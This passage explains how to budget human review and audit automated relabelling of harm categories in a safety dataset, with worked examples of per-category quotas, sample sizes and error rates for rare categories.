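A review budget also needs quotas, or common kinds of harm will use most of it. Suppose a cleaner flags 5,000 labels, of which 100 concern coded threats, and the developer can afford 1,000 reviews. Choosing at random would cover about 20 of the threats. If there are ten harm categories, a minimum of 60 reviews for each covers at least 60 threats and leaves 400 reviews to allocate by how serious a labeling error would be. The threats that nobody reviews, at most 40, should keep their original labels, or the quota will protect only part of the category.

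Conversations labelled "safe" have no harm category, so the developer has to sort them by subject. Otherwise the quotas will miss examples like the nurse's question about overdoses. Reviewers should also check some flags picked at random from the whole dataset, because nobody can set a quota for a kind of harm that is not on the list.

Changes that the program makes without review need an audit.

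1. For each harm category and each direction of change, draw a random sample of the changed labels.
2. Mix in some unchanged ones, hide which are which, and have people who know the subject judge them by the dataset's written rule.
3. Count how many changes replaced a right label.
4. If too few of the changes in a category were right to meet the cost rule, restore the original labels there. This is possible only if the developer has kept them.

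The samples can be fairly small. To be 95% confident that more than 91% of the changes in a category are right, the developer needs to check 32 and find no mistakes, or check 51 and find only one. Checking 32 changes in each of 20 categories would take about 53 hours at five minutes each.

A pooled audit would take less work but could miss the problem. Suppose a program makes 950 changes to common kinds of example and gets 94% of them right, then makes 50 changes to a rare kind and gets 54% right. Overall, 92% of the changes are right, which passes the 91% test even though nearly half of the changes to the rare kind are false corrections.

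The developer should also calculate what share of the correct labels in each category the program wrongly changed. Suppose that in both a common and a rare category, half the labels it changed had been correct. If the common category had 20,000 correct labels and the program changed 600 labels, it lost 300 correct ones, or 1.5%. If the rare category had 200 correct labels and the program changed 60, it lost 30, or 15%.
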